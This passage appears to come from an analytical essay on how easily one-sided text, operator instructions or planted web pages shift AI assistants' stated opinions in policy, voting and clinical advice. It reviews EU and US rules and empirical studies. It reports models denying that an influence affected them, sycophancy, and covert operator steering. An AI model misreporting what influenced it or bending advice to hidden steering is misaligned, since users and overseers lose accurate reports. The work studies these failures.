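Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, concedes more. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can change people's minds, but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part compared with getting someone's attention and, harder still, shifting a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a real saving but not a dramatic one. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* similarly predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news however widely they use AI. These arguments challenge the claim that a steerable model could shift many decisions with little effort, in particular the premise that large numbers of people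 will put the same contested questions to the same model, but they do not address the model's own steerability.

Both arguments are stronger against propaganda than against decision support. A propaganda campaign has to win the attention of people who would rather be doing something else, whereas the official has chosen to ask the assistant a question, so Simon's bottleneck mostly no longer applies. An outsider still has to get their text in front of the assistant, but in a public consultation they only need to submit a letter.

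An assistant may also meet Mercier's conditions for persuasion more easily than an advertiser can. In a passage quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, Mercier writes that changing people's minds takes long-established trust, clearly demonstrated expertise and sound arguments. An assistant that has drafted an official's reports reliably for a year may have the trust and expertise, and it can produce plausible arguments on request. The reviewer thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested deception can work even on people.

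Vigilance about sources also helps only if people examine the right source, and here the official is judging the competence and goodwill of the assistant rather than those of the organiser who wrote the template. Comparing the answer with existing knowledge still works, but it works best for people who know the subject well and so need advice least.

### A model that agrees with the last brief

The main objection to this defence is that a steerable model may not be weighing reasons. Suppose the official gives the assistant the opponents' file and it answers 42, then gives it the supporters' file in a fresh session and it answers 75. A human adviser who did this would soon be known for agreeing with whoever spoke to them last.

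Cisneros-Velarde's results partly support both sides. In all five models, one-sided arguments never reduced the number of answers that agreed with them, and mostly increased it. Some reductions might have been expected, since a critical reader sometimes finishes a weak case less convinced than before. But arguments borrowed from other questions, even questions in the same broad class, had a weaker effect, which suggests that the models were responding to what the arguments said. Weighing reasons requires responding to their content, but it also requires telling good reasons from bad ones.

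Defenders can reply that even a perfect reasoner would give different answers on Monday and Tuesday. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) describes a persuader who has a collection of true facts and chooses which of them to reveal. The persuader succeeds if some selection R satisfies

π(E | R) ≥ p

where E is the claim at issue, π(E | R) is the probability that the listener gives to E after learning the facts in R, and p is the level of belief that the persuader wants.

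Suppose six independent facts bear on whether the charge would help the city. Three of them each double the odds that it would, and the other three each halve them. A reader who starts at 50% and learns all six ends at 50%. With only the three favourable facts, the same reader ends with odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%, and with only the unfavourable ones, at about 11%. The reader reasons correctly from true facts each time, and the estimates differ only because the selection does. A large swing between two one-sided files therefore does not prove that the reader cannot reason.

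The obvious remedy is to supply both sides, as deliberative polls do by giving citizens balanced briefings before asking their opinions. Mill wrote that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that", and thought that someone who has not heard the other side should suspend judgement. He also wanted people to hear each case from those who believe it. For the official, that would mean attaching real letters from supporters, since an opposing case written by the assistant might be weaker. The Overton pluralism of Sorensen and colleagues would make two-sided answers routine. They recognise that this risks false balance, in which a fringe position appears as respectable as a well-supported one. They suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that the models of the time were bad at this.

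The official can also test the objection by giving the assistant both files in one order, then the other. An assistant that weighs reasons should reach about the same answer each time. If it sides with whichever file comes last, the critics are right about that assistant.

The cure fails when users do not know that a side is missing. The official at least knows that the city received letters from supporters. A councillor whose assistant answers from three web pages may not know that the same trade association paid for all of them. The facts may be true and the reasoning correct, as in the example that ended at 89%, so nothing in the answer looks wrong. The councillor would have to ask why the assistant found those three facts and no others. An assistant could point out that everything it found supports one side, but it would need some sign that other evidence exists.

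*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) explains why the user's expectations matter. In one example, Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion. She gives sound arguments for a view she sincerely holds, but deliberately withholds true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and holds that it usually wrongs a listener who has no compelling reason to expect it. People do expect it from salespeople and politicians, and can look elsewhere for the facts they leave out. Omitting weaker points for lack of space does not count as rational manipulation.

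By this standard, the residents who wrote to the city manipulated nobody, because everyone expects an objector's letter to be one-sided. But that expectation can disappear when an assistant turns the letters into a calm recommendation in its own voice. If the assistant never saw the supporters' case, it suppressed nothing, and there may be nobody in Anna's position to blame, but the official can still end up as poorly informed as Bob. Supplying both sides therefore answers the objection only for users who can tell whose case they have been reading, and the risk argument assumes that they often cannot.

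## The case for safety duties only in some uses, and what current rules say

On the middle view, whether developers and operators should owe safety duties depends on who moved the model's stance, whether the user knows, and how much harm a bad decision could do. They should owe these duties when a voter asks an assistant which party to support, because the voter may have no idea what shaped the answer. They should not owe them when a student asks the same assistant to argue against a congestion charge, because the student knowingly chose that position, even though the model is equally steerable in both uses.

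Authorised and unauthorised steerability differ in who does the steering. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* describes a dilemma: safety requires that builders can steer a model reliably and security requires that attackers cannot, but similar methods often work for both. The middle view avoids some of this conflict by leaving the model as steerable as it is and attaching duties to particular uses. But even authorised steering of opinions can mislead users. The vendor with an interest in car parks is a legitimate operator, yet a secret instruction from it to oppose the charge would still mislead the official. Duties under the middle view therefore also have to depend on what the user knows.

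### Four uses

Users of a debate-practice tool want a large shift. An official preparing for a hearing needs the assistant to argue the objectors' case as forcefully as the objectors will, so a model that kept drifting back to 60 out of 100 would be useless. The official chose the side and is not relying on the output for advice. Under the middle view, the tool therefore needs little more than a label, in case somebody later pastes the speech into a briefing paper.

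A voting-advice tool asks people for their views on a list of issues and names the party that agrees with them most. Its answer should change when the voter's views or the parties' positions change, and only then. Suppose a voter agrees with party A on 18 of 30 statements and with party B on 15, then switches from opposing the congestion charge to supporting it. If A opposes the charge and B supports it, the totals should become 17 and 16. If 50 new web pages praising party B also change the result, the tool is faulty. Testers can check for both the correct change and the faulty one because the parties' positions are on record. Although one person's vote rarely decides an election, a fault in a popular tool could affect many voters in the same week, and the election would be hard to rerun.

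A clinical or official AI adviser is harder to regulate because its answers should follow the evidence. If a new trial shows that a drug damages the kidneys, a doctor wants the assistant's recommendation to change that day, but not because the manufacturer has filled the web with favourable summaries. The patient, who has most to lose, may never see the conversation. Because both the trial and the summaries are third-party text, requiring the assistant to hold firm against such text would be a mistake. More suitable duties would be to test it with slanted files before deployment and to record which documents it read.

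The middle view is hardest to apply to general chatbots. The same person may ask one for a recipe, a view on the congestion charge and advice about a prescription. The developer cannot know in advance how much depends on the answers, and the user may not know whether an operator's instruction or a web page has influenced the answers. A duty could begin when the conversation turns to a vote or a treatment, but the chatbot would then have to recognise that the subject had changed.

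### The Dutch warning about voting advice

In October 2025, about a week before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority urged voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote* reports that chatbots gave a highly distorted and polarised picture of Dutch politics in the authority's test. The authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, objected that nobody could verify how the chatbots worked, and called on developers to prevent this use. BABL AI's *Dutch Regulator Warns AI Chatbots Gave Misleading Voting Advice Ahead of Elections* contrasts them with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two Dutch voting tools that analyse party positions openly. It also reports the authority's view that any AI tool giving electoral advice should meet the EU's requirements for high-risk systems.

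The authority found that the chatbots tended to recommend the same two parties whatever preferences the testers gave them, so their fault was not that they were too easy to sway. In *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the civil liberties group Liberties reported a related weakness in ChatGPT and Gemini, which it tested before the 2026 Hungarian election. It gave them sets of beliefs that matched parties' positions, and both had difficulty linking some sets to the right party.

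A voting aid can therefore fail if outsiders have too much influence on it or if the voter has too little. Limiting steerability alone would not fix the voter's lack of influence and might make it worse. Duties attached to the use can cover both failures, which is one reason to favour the middle view. However, the Dutch authority judged only voting advice, so its warning does not show that a chatbot is unsafe for someone who wants to understand the arguments about road pricing.

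### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some practices and classes certain uses as high-risk. High-risk uses remain legal, but providers (the companies that put the systems on the market) must assess and reduce the risks and make human oversight possible.

Article 5(1)(a) contains the ban on manipulation. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it applies only if four conditions hold together:

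1. Somebody markets, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques have the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A system can break the ban even if nobody intends the effect. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. Even if its provider wanted only to promote healthy habits, the chatbot would break the ban if serious harm was foreseeable and the provider had taken no suitable precautions. The Commission also notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they help it game the human feedback used in training. This is close to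 an explanation of sycophancy. But incidental manipulative behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The Commission wants the ban read narrowly in any case, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The official's assistant would probably fail two of the four conditions. When it reads 340 copies of a letter and drops 18 points, the letters have influenced the assistant, but the assistant has not used a manipulative technique on the official. The Commission mainly lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms, and a badly judged road charge does not fit easily among them. The vendor's secret instruction is a more plausible case. The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation partly by whether people know about the influence, and it says accurate information can still mislead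 if its presentation distorts the decision. Somebody would still have to show significant harm. About a year after the ban took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under Article 5, so enforcement has given no guidance on such cases.

High-risk status depends mainly on what the provider intends a system to do. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, and point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". It doesn't matter whether the system succeeds or whether a party, a company or a campaign group runs it. People must also see its output directly, so a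 tool that schedules a party's rallies is exempt.

| Use | Likely treatment under the AI Act | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Debate practice | Not on the high-risk list | None |
| General chatbot | Outside point 8(b) if it refuses voting advice or gives only neutral election information; otherwise unclear | 2 December 2027, if covered |
| Voting advice | High-risk under point 8(b) | 2 December 2027 |
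| Helping a judge apply the law to a case | High-risk under point 8(a) | 2 December 2027 |
| Clinical advice | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Advising an official on a congestion charge | Apparently not on the list | None |

Most of the Annex III duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act. The wording of Article 5(1)(a) and Annex III did not change. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

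A system stays on the list even when a person is involved in the decision, because the European Commission reasons that human oversight cannot change what a system is for. A provider therefore cannot avoid the duties by requiring someone to approve the output, but it can avoid them by showing that the system does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. Nor can a provider avoid them by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If one module summarises a file, another recommends a decision, and together they materially influence the result, the Commission treats them as one system.

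The court examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* come close to the problem of slanted files. Software that only transcribes hearings is not high-risk, but that could change if another system then summarised the transcripts or selected the key arguments for the judge. One-sided material could do the most damage at that stage. The duties for high-risk systems seem not to apply to an assistant that does the same with letters about a congestion charge, because general policy advice is not a listed use. If the city put the charge to a referendum, a campaign chatbot built to win votes for it would be high-risk, but the assistant that helped the official decide whether to propose the charge would still not be.

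### Codes, purchasing rules and developers' policies

Other rules deal with persuasive power or political bias. Signatories to the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to assess their most capable models for several large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake, who could include officials. However, an organiser who collects 340 sincere signatures is hardly distorting anyone's beliefs strategically, and measuring how well a model persuades people reveals little about how easily text sways the model.

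The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order therefore addresses a deliberate, fixed slant. A federal transport official whose assistant lowered its score from 60 to 42 after reading letters could not easily complain under it, because no developer had encoded the lower score. But the order's exception resembles the middle view, since it allows steering that the user requested or can detect.

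Google DeepMind and OpenAI classify persuasion differently, though neither company was deciding about steerability. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which describes the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had already removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through the *Model Spec*, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's choice is closer to the middle view because it regulates what people do with persuasive models rather than the capability itself.

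The *Model Spec* does directly address one cause of steerability, sycophancy. OpenAI does not want the assistant to change its stance solely to agree with the user. On a plain reading, this rule covers a drop caused by the official's own remarks but not one caused by other people's letters. OpenAI also bars its models from helping to tailor political persuasion to the characteristics of particular individuals or groups, but allows persuasive political writing for a general audience, which a debate-practice tool needs.

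Anthropic's constitution, published in its current form in January 2026, includes a useful test for protecting users' independence of mind. Under this test, influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing has probably gone wrong. This would rule out a deliberate trick, but it helps less when a model has absorbed the slant of a file without any sign of it, because the model then has nothing to disclose. Both companies' documents describe how a model should behave, but neither sets a maximum stance shift above which the company would delay a release.

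### Would any rule cover a model that is merely easy to sway?

High-risk systems come closest to being covered. Article 15 of the AI Act requires them to be robust and to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their output. If a party could change a voting tool's recommendations by publishing 50 flattering web pages, a regulator could reasonably call that a failure of robustness. The argument is weaker for a judge's AI assistant that leans towards whichever side files the longer brief, because filing a long brief is legitimate and being persuaded by one may not count as a vulnerability. Article 14 also requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on the output. That might help users notice a bad answer, but it doesn't improve the answer.

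Outside the high-risk list, current rules leave a wide gap. An assistant can be easy to sway even if nobody intends to manipulate the user and the assistant has neither unusual persuasive power nor a consistent political leaning. Its answers might be balanced on average over many files.

Legislators can avoid this gap by writing rules that do not depend on a system's stated purpose. The European Union did this in the Digital Omnibus by banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. A provider can break that ban even if its system has another purpose, provided that such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A similar test for advice would depend on whether ordinary one-sided text predictably changes a system's recommendations, and whether the provider has done anything about it. But unlike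 a non-consensual intimate image, which is plainly wrong, a changed recommendation might be correct, so regulators would first need an agreed way to tell warranted updates from unwarranted ones.

### Where duties by use run into trouble

People who see steerability as a general safety concern object that a list of uses misses systems that people consult for everything. *Caught between grand ambitions and small print* identifies this problem in EU law, since OpenAI or Google does not, in principle, decide whether someone will use a general-purpose system to influence votes. The draft guidelines partly close this gap, because only chatbots with sufficient safeguards clearly stay outside point 8(b). In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes this rule but finds that it is buried in the drafting and that its scope is unclear. The Commission plans to adopt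 the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Even a clear rule of this kind would be easy to bypass by accident. Euronews (2025) reported a proposal that chatbots should refuse voting advice as they already refuse help with improvised weapons. On the day before a local election fought largely over a congestion charge, a chatbot could refuse to name a party and still answer a question about whether the charge is a good idea. If it refused that question too, it would be useless for ordinary political discussion. More voters may well ask about issues than about parties.

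The boundaries between uses are also unclear. A speech from a debate-practice session can end up in a briefing paper, and an official with no specialist software may open a general chatbot. Under the Act, an organisation that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes responsible for it. The Digital Omnibus requires the original provider to supply documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not put the system to high-risk use. If the provider has ruled out such use, a city's software vendor might owe all the duties while knowing little about how the model responds to slanted files, and the original provider, which is best placed to run the tests, would not have to help.

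Those who regard steerability as ordinary responsiveness to argument worry instead that, if refusing to give voting advice exempts a chatbot from regulation, providers will choose refusal as the easiest way to comply. A voter who wants help comparing two parties on road pricing may then get only a link to their websites, and people with little time for politics would lose most. The European Commission accepts that political influence is a legitimate part of elections and presents the high-risk rules as a way to make such systems trustworthy, not to suppress them, but providers may still prefer to avoid the paperwork. The burden is also uneven, because a simple questionnaire with fixed scoring does not count as AI, while a more helpful tool that discusses a voter's answers would probably have to meet every requirement.

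A partial answer is for developers to measure how far any general model's stance moves under slanted input and give the results to operators. Limits on that movement would apply only in voting tools, courts, clinics and similar uses. This gives up part of the middle view, since every developer of a general model would have at least one duty. The duty would be worth imposing only if such tests can distinguish a model that weighs reasons from one that follows its most recent input.

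## How far models' stated opinions move

Estimates of how much models change their stated opinions vary widely, because the size of the shift depends heavily on what the model has read and how the researchers let it answer. In one set of experiments, GPT-5 changed 73% of its answers after one kind of task and 2% after another.

### A few one-sided sentences

Cisneros-Velarde ran the simplest test, with 30 yes-or-no questions on history, politics and religion. One question is whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches, was a good religious event. Each question comes with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same answer, for a total of 132 arguments. One argument about the Schism is that it allowed distinct Christian traditions to develop.

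The five models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to gpt-oss-120b, a much larger one from OpenAI. Some prompts contained a direct question, while others contained a statement for the model to confirm. The arguments appeared either as a block of text or as an invented conversation in which the model had already agreed with each one. The model had to answer YES or NO in half the tests, and "I agree" or "I disagree" in the other half.

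Without any arguments, gpt-oss-120b answered YES to 4 of the 30 direct questions (13.3%), NO to 9, and was neutral on the other 17. After reading the arguments as a block, it answered YES to 18 (60%). Of the 14 questions that changed to YES, 9 had been neutral and 5 had been NO, so the arguments more often moved the model from neutral to YES than reversed a NO.

The format of the prompt made a large difference. When the same arguments appeared as an invented conversation, gpt-oss-120b's YES answers rose only from 4 to 5. But when it had to choose between "I agree" and "I disagree", the conversation raised agreement from 1 question to 17, compared with 12 when the arguments appeared as a block. When the prompts ended with "Right?" and asked for YES or NO, all five models gave neutral answers throughout, apart from a single NO. With the same questions and arguments, a tester could therefore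 report that gpt-oss-120b changed its stated opinion on more than half of the questions or on none.

Most stances stayed negative or neutral. Averaged over all the tests with direct questions, the arguments persuaded the models on about 28% of questions. Seven arguments did not reliably work better than three.

The 60% figure may also be too high. The sample prompt for that version lists the arguments, asserts that the Great Schism was a good religious event, and then asks whether it was. If the other prompts follow the same pattern, they gave the model a conclusion as well as arguments for it. Cisneros-Velarde asked each question 50 times, but set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. A model gives nearly the same answer every time at that setting, so the repetition adds little information.

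Kaur's questionnaire study tested four older models on 62 propositions, using arguments written by GPT-4. The average size of the shift in their answers ranged from 0.48 to 1.44 on a scale from −2 to 2, depending on the model, the side argued and whether the model had already answered once. A shift of 1 is roughly the difference between agreeing and strongly agreeing.

But these averages ignore direction. DeepSeek-R1's average position barely changed, from 0.39 with no argument to 0.35 with a supporting one, yet its answers shifted by 0.55 on average because some rose while others fell. Opposing arguments moved its average position to −0.53. Kaur also told the models to answer however controversial the topic was, and asked for the "correct" opinion to reduce refusals. The results therefore describe models instructed to take a side, which an official's assistant might not do unprompted.

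### Debate, reading and research

Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task and then asked the question again. In two of the tasks, another model either debated with it or tried to persuade it over ten rounds. In the other two, it read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a topic on the web. The researchers also set practical problems in which each possible action implied a view. A model that endorses veganism, for example, may or may not choose a vegan restaurant. The table gives the share of stated opinions that changed, then the share of actions.

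| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7%, 40.6% | 24.9%, 40.0% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 72.7%, 43.3% | 27.2%, 37.8% | Not tested |
| Reading | 13.5%, 10.1% | 18.4%, 17.8% | 27.2%, 23.3% |
| Own research | 1.7%, 9.9% | 10.6%, 14.9% | 10.8%, 24.7% |

The persuasion figures are for a technique that relies on relevant facts. Four other techniques, including appeals to empathy and to shared values, changed 61% to 66% of GPT-5's stated opinions.

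GPT-5's stated opinions shifted far more under persuasion (72.7%) than when it looked things up for itself (1.7%). Because the tasks used different questions, this gap does not show that models are easy to persuade but firm when they do their own research. The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions on political issues such as gun control. The persuasion and debate tasks used moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety issues, and the researchers picked safety requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. A model that changes its answer on whether to help with a risky request has not changed its stance on a contested question in the ordinary sense.

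Comparing reading with research is fairer because both tasks used the same questions, and research still moved every model's stated opinions less. This is probably because the research software mostly kept short excerpts and summaries, partly due to copyright restrictions, whereas the reading task gave models long documents. An assistant's stated opinions may therefore move less if it browses a few websites about congestion charges than if it reads all 400 letters in full.

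After reading conservative texts, GPT-5 gave conservative answers 7.2 percentage points more often, up from 21.6%. After reading progressive texts, it gave them 1.4 points less often. Both net shifts are well below the 13.5% of answers that changed, presumably because some answers moved against the text and cancelled out others. When the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question, the shifts did not consistently shrink, which suggests that a text's general slant matters as well as its specific claims.

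Models' stated opinions and actions can change by different amounts, which makes safety tests harder to design. After doing its own research, Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its stated opinions but 24.7% of its actions. Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated opinions more than its actions. In the longer conversations, stated opinions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing. A test that only asked for opinions could pass an assistant that still rated the congestion charge at 60 but had started giving objectors more space in its briefings.

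Arguments from real debates seem to move models less than arguments written for an experiment. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb et al., 2026) turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with four Qwen and Llama models. The models challenged the human debater in 62.8% of their final replies and accepted the argument in about 21%. When simulated users with assigned political views made the arguments, the models accepted them in about 55% of final replies.

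The results differ partly because the simulated users were told to keep pressing the same point, while the real debaters were addressing another person and often moved on to something else. Some simulated users were also defending a position the model already held. Accepting an argument is also a weaker result than changing sides, since an assistant can accept that a charge would hurt some shopkeepers and still support the charge.

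Elbouanani and colleagues also showed models both sides of a debate in the same conversation, which is closer to the official's mixed file. The models preferred the left-leaning debater in 61% of comparisons and the right-leaning one in 33%. The pattern persisted in a separate test where debaters with different politics defended the same position. Supplying both sides may therefore make the input less slanted, but models may still not treat the two sides evenly.

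### Prompts that contain no argument

Models' answers can also change a lot when the added text gives them hardly any reason to change. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models to make moral choices, such as which of two groups to save from death. They asked each question with no added influence, with an influence favouring one option, and with the same influence favouring the other. Most of the influences were single sentences, such as one in which the user says they would personally prefer to save a particular group.

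The models came from five families and included GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Across three sets of questions, the influences changed how often a model chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Repeating the original question with no influence changed that rate by only 1 to 2.5 points, so randomness cannot explain the result. In an extreme case, a version of DeepSeek chose one age group 47% of the time by default. Adding a sentence about what a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would do changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

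Some influences backfired, moving the model away from the option they favoured. This happened in 17.7% of the statistically significant effects on questions about saving lives and 10.5% of those on questions about social stereotypes. GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off accounted for much of this, since about three-quarters of its significant effects on those questions backfired. Other models' written reasoning suggests one cause, as they often objected that the influence was discriminatory and then overcorrected. The rate was only 0.2% on a set of everyday dilemmas where the influence appealed to a value rather than a demographic group. The congestion charge is probably more like those dilemmas, so an organiser's 340 letters would be unlikely to backfire.

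Asking a model whether the added text influenced it is a poor way to find out. When questioned after backfires, models correctly identified the influence but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* found a larger shift when models were given the role of a staunch defender of either government authority or individual rights. The study describes 144 situations in which a government restricts a right, and scores the model's written response from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). In English, the average gap between the two roles was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B scored 2.27 with no instruction and almost 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.4 in the same role.

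The gap of 3.10 is not comparable with the effect of a few arguments, because a model that argues for government authority when told to is following instructions. The gap is better evidence of what an operator could do. A vendor with an interest in car parks could probably get a large shift with one sentence in the standing instructions, whereas the letter-writers would have to rely on arguments and repetition, which have weaker effects.

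### Whether newer models move less

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the stated opinions of some newer commercial models are harder to reverse, but not that newer models are firmer in general. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Three were closed commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download.

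The researchers first changed only the loaded terms in a question, for instance replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side the open-weight models took in 16.9% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the commercial models. The researchers then built an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The commercial models had less of an advantage in this test. In free-form answers, their positions on a five-point scale differed by 0.70 to 1.79 points depending on the assumption, compared with 1.02 to 2.21 points for the open-weight models.

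A model's release date did not predict these results well. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 2026, was more sensitive to loaded terms in its written answers than Mistral Large, from 2024. On multiple-choice questions, Google's Gemma 3 was about as sensitive to loaded terms as Gemma 2, but it adapted more to users who stated their politics. The gap between its answers to liberal and conservative users was 1.47 points, compared with 1.11 for Gemma 2.

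Larger models are not always firmer, either. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six older models out of correct answers, and the smaller of two Qwen models resisted better than one ten times its size. Extra reasoning can have mixed effects. On the life-saving questions, Blandfort and colleagues found that reasoning cut the effect of users' preferences and emotional appeals by about two-thirds, but more than tripled the effect of worked examples that favoured one group.

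The three commercial models are smaller, cheaper members of their families, so their results may not carry over to the strongest models a city could buy. The test also used loaded questions instead of lists of arguments, so GPT-6 Luna's low score does not mean it would resist the sentences that shifted gpt-oss-120b's stated opinions.

### What the tests leave out

Some of the movement in any such test could be ordinary variation between runs. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured this variation in consumer chatbots without giving them any arguments. Five chatbot set-ups scored 40 decisions by US presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial), twice a day for 30 days. Two runs on the same day gave scores with opposite signs less than 1% of the time for Claude models and almost 4% of the time for Gemini.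 Variation of that size could explain some of the smallest effects, such as a 4% reversal rate, but not a model changing a quarter of its answers.

Variation over longer periods is a bigger problem. Vasilyev found that three changes to the services during the month shifted the chatbots' judgements, with little or no sign in the interface. A city that tested its assistant in September and again with a different set of letters in October might mistake the effect of a developer's change for an effect of the letters. To avoid this, it would need to test both sets several times on the same day.

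Forced choices are harder to correct for. A model restricted to YES or NO cannot say that the charge is a good idea if the city first improves its buses, as an official's assistant could. To make the stereotype questions fit their design, Blandfort and colleagues removed the option of answering "unknown", which is often the sensible response. The answer format can change a study's conclusion as well as its numbers. In the human rights study's small comparison with four people, none of its models differed significantly from the human ratings when they answered with a number, but nine of eleven did when they answered in writing.

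The inputs also differ from most real files, such as hundreds of letters that repeat one another and include a minority on the other side. Cisneros-Velarde used a few short sentences, and Geng and colleagues used whole books. Many of the models are several generations old, and some are far smaller than those people now consult.

None of these experiments has a human reader, so none of them measures pass-through.

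### How to tell whether the format causes the movement

The clearest way to show that a shift in opinion is an artefact of the test format would be to give the same model the same question and arguments in two formats. One would make it choose between fixed options. The other would let it write its recommendation freely or decline to take a side, and people who did not know which arguments it had read would score the response. If the arguments changed the fixed choices but not the written recommendations, the format would be producing the shift.

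Loaded terms reversed GPT-6 Luna's side in 20.9% of multiple-choice comparisons. In free text, the average rate for the three commercial models was only 1.2%, so GPT-6 Luna's own rate cannot have been much above 3.6%. Most of its reversals therefore seem to depend on the format. The free-text rate is uncertain, however, because it combines scores from three other models, and one model's scores alone give an average of 11.3%. Loaded terms also moved GPT-6 Luna's written answers by 0.36 points on average, so the format does not explain the whole effect. All ten models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested moved in the expected direction in both formats.

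Neither of the two studies that used lists of arguments includes an equivalent comparison. Cisneros-Velarde and Kaur both required models to choose from fixed options, and the "Right?" prompts show how much the wording can matter. The rise from 13.3% to 60% is therefore good evidence that one-sided arguments can change a forced answer, but weak evidence of how often they would change the advice an official reads.

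## Whether models move for good reasons or merely defer

If the assistant lowers its rating from 60 to 42 after reading the letters, it may have weighed them or merely deferred to them, and the size of the drop does not show which. To tell the two apart, we need a standard for how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory.

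### How far evidence should move an opinion

The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

The last fraction is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.60 that the charge would cut traffic, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A consultant then says that it would. If the consultant is 1.5 times as likely to say so when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. An answer of 0.95 would be an over-update, because it would be justified only if the consultant were almost 13 times as likely to say so when the claim is true.

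This calculation works only for claims that are true or false, so it covers only the factual parts of the official's question, such as the effects on traffic, trade and pollution. For the other parts, it still implies that text that was equally likely to arrive either way should not change an opinion.

Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as a standard, without claiming that models follow it. In ordinary conversation nobody knows a model's exact starting confidence or how informative a source is, and earlier research found that models' answers often depart from the rule. Shapira and colleagues also do not fault a model for following good evidence to a wrong answer.

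### What a one-sided brief is worth

A brief from an advocate needs a different calculation, because the advocate chose what went into it. Suppose a clean-air charity searches for arguments that the charge would cut traffic and sends the official five good ones. If it had a 95% chance of finding five when the claim is true and a 90% chance when it is false, finding them multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and the assistant should move from 0.60 to about 0.61. If the five were instead independent findings picked at random, each 1.5 times as likely to turn up when the claim is true, they would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and take the assistant from 0.60 to 0.92.

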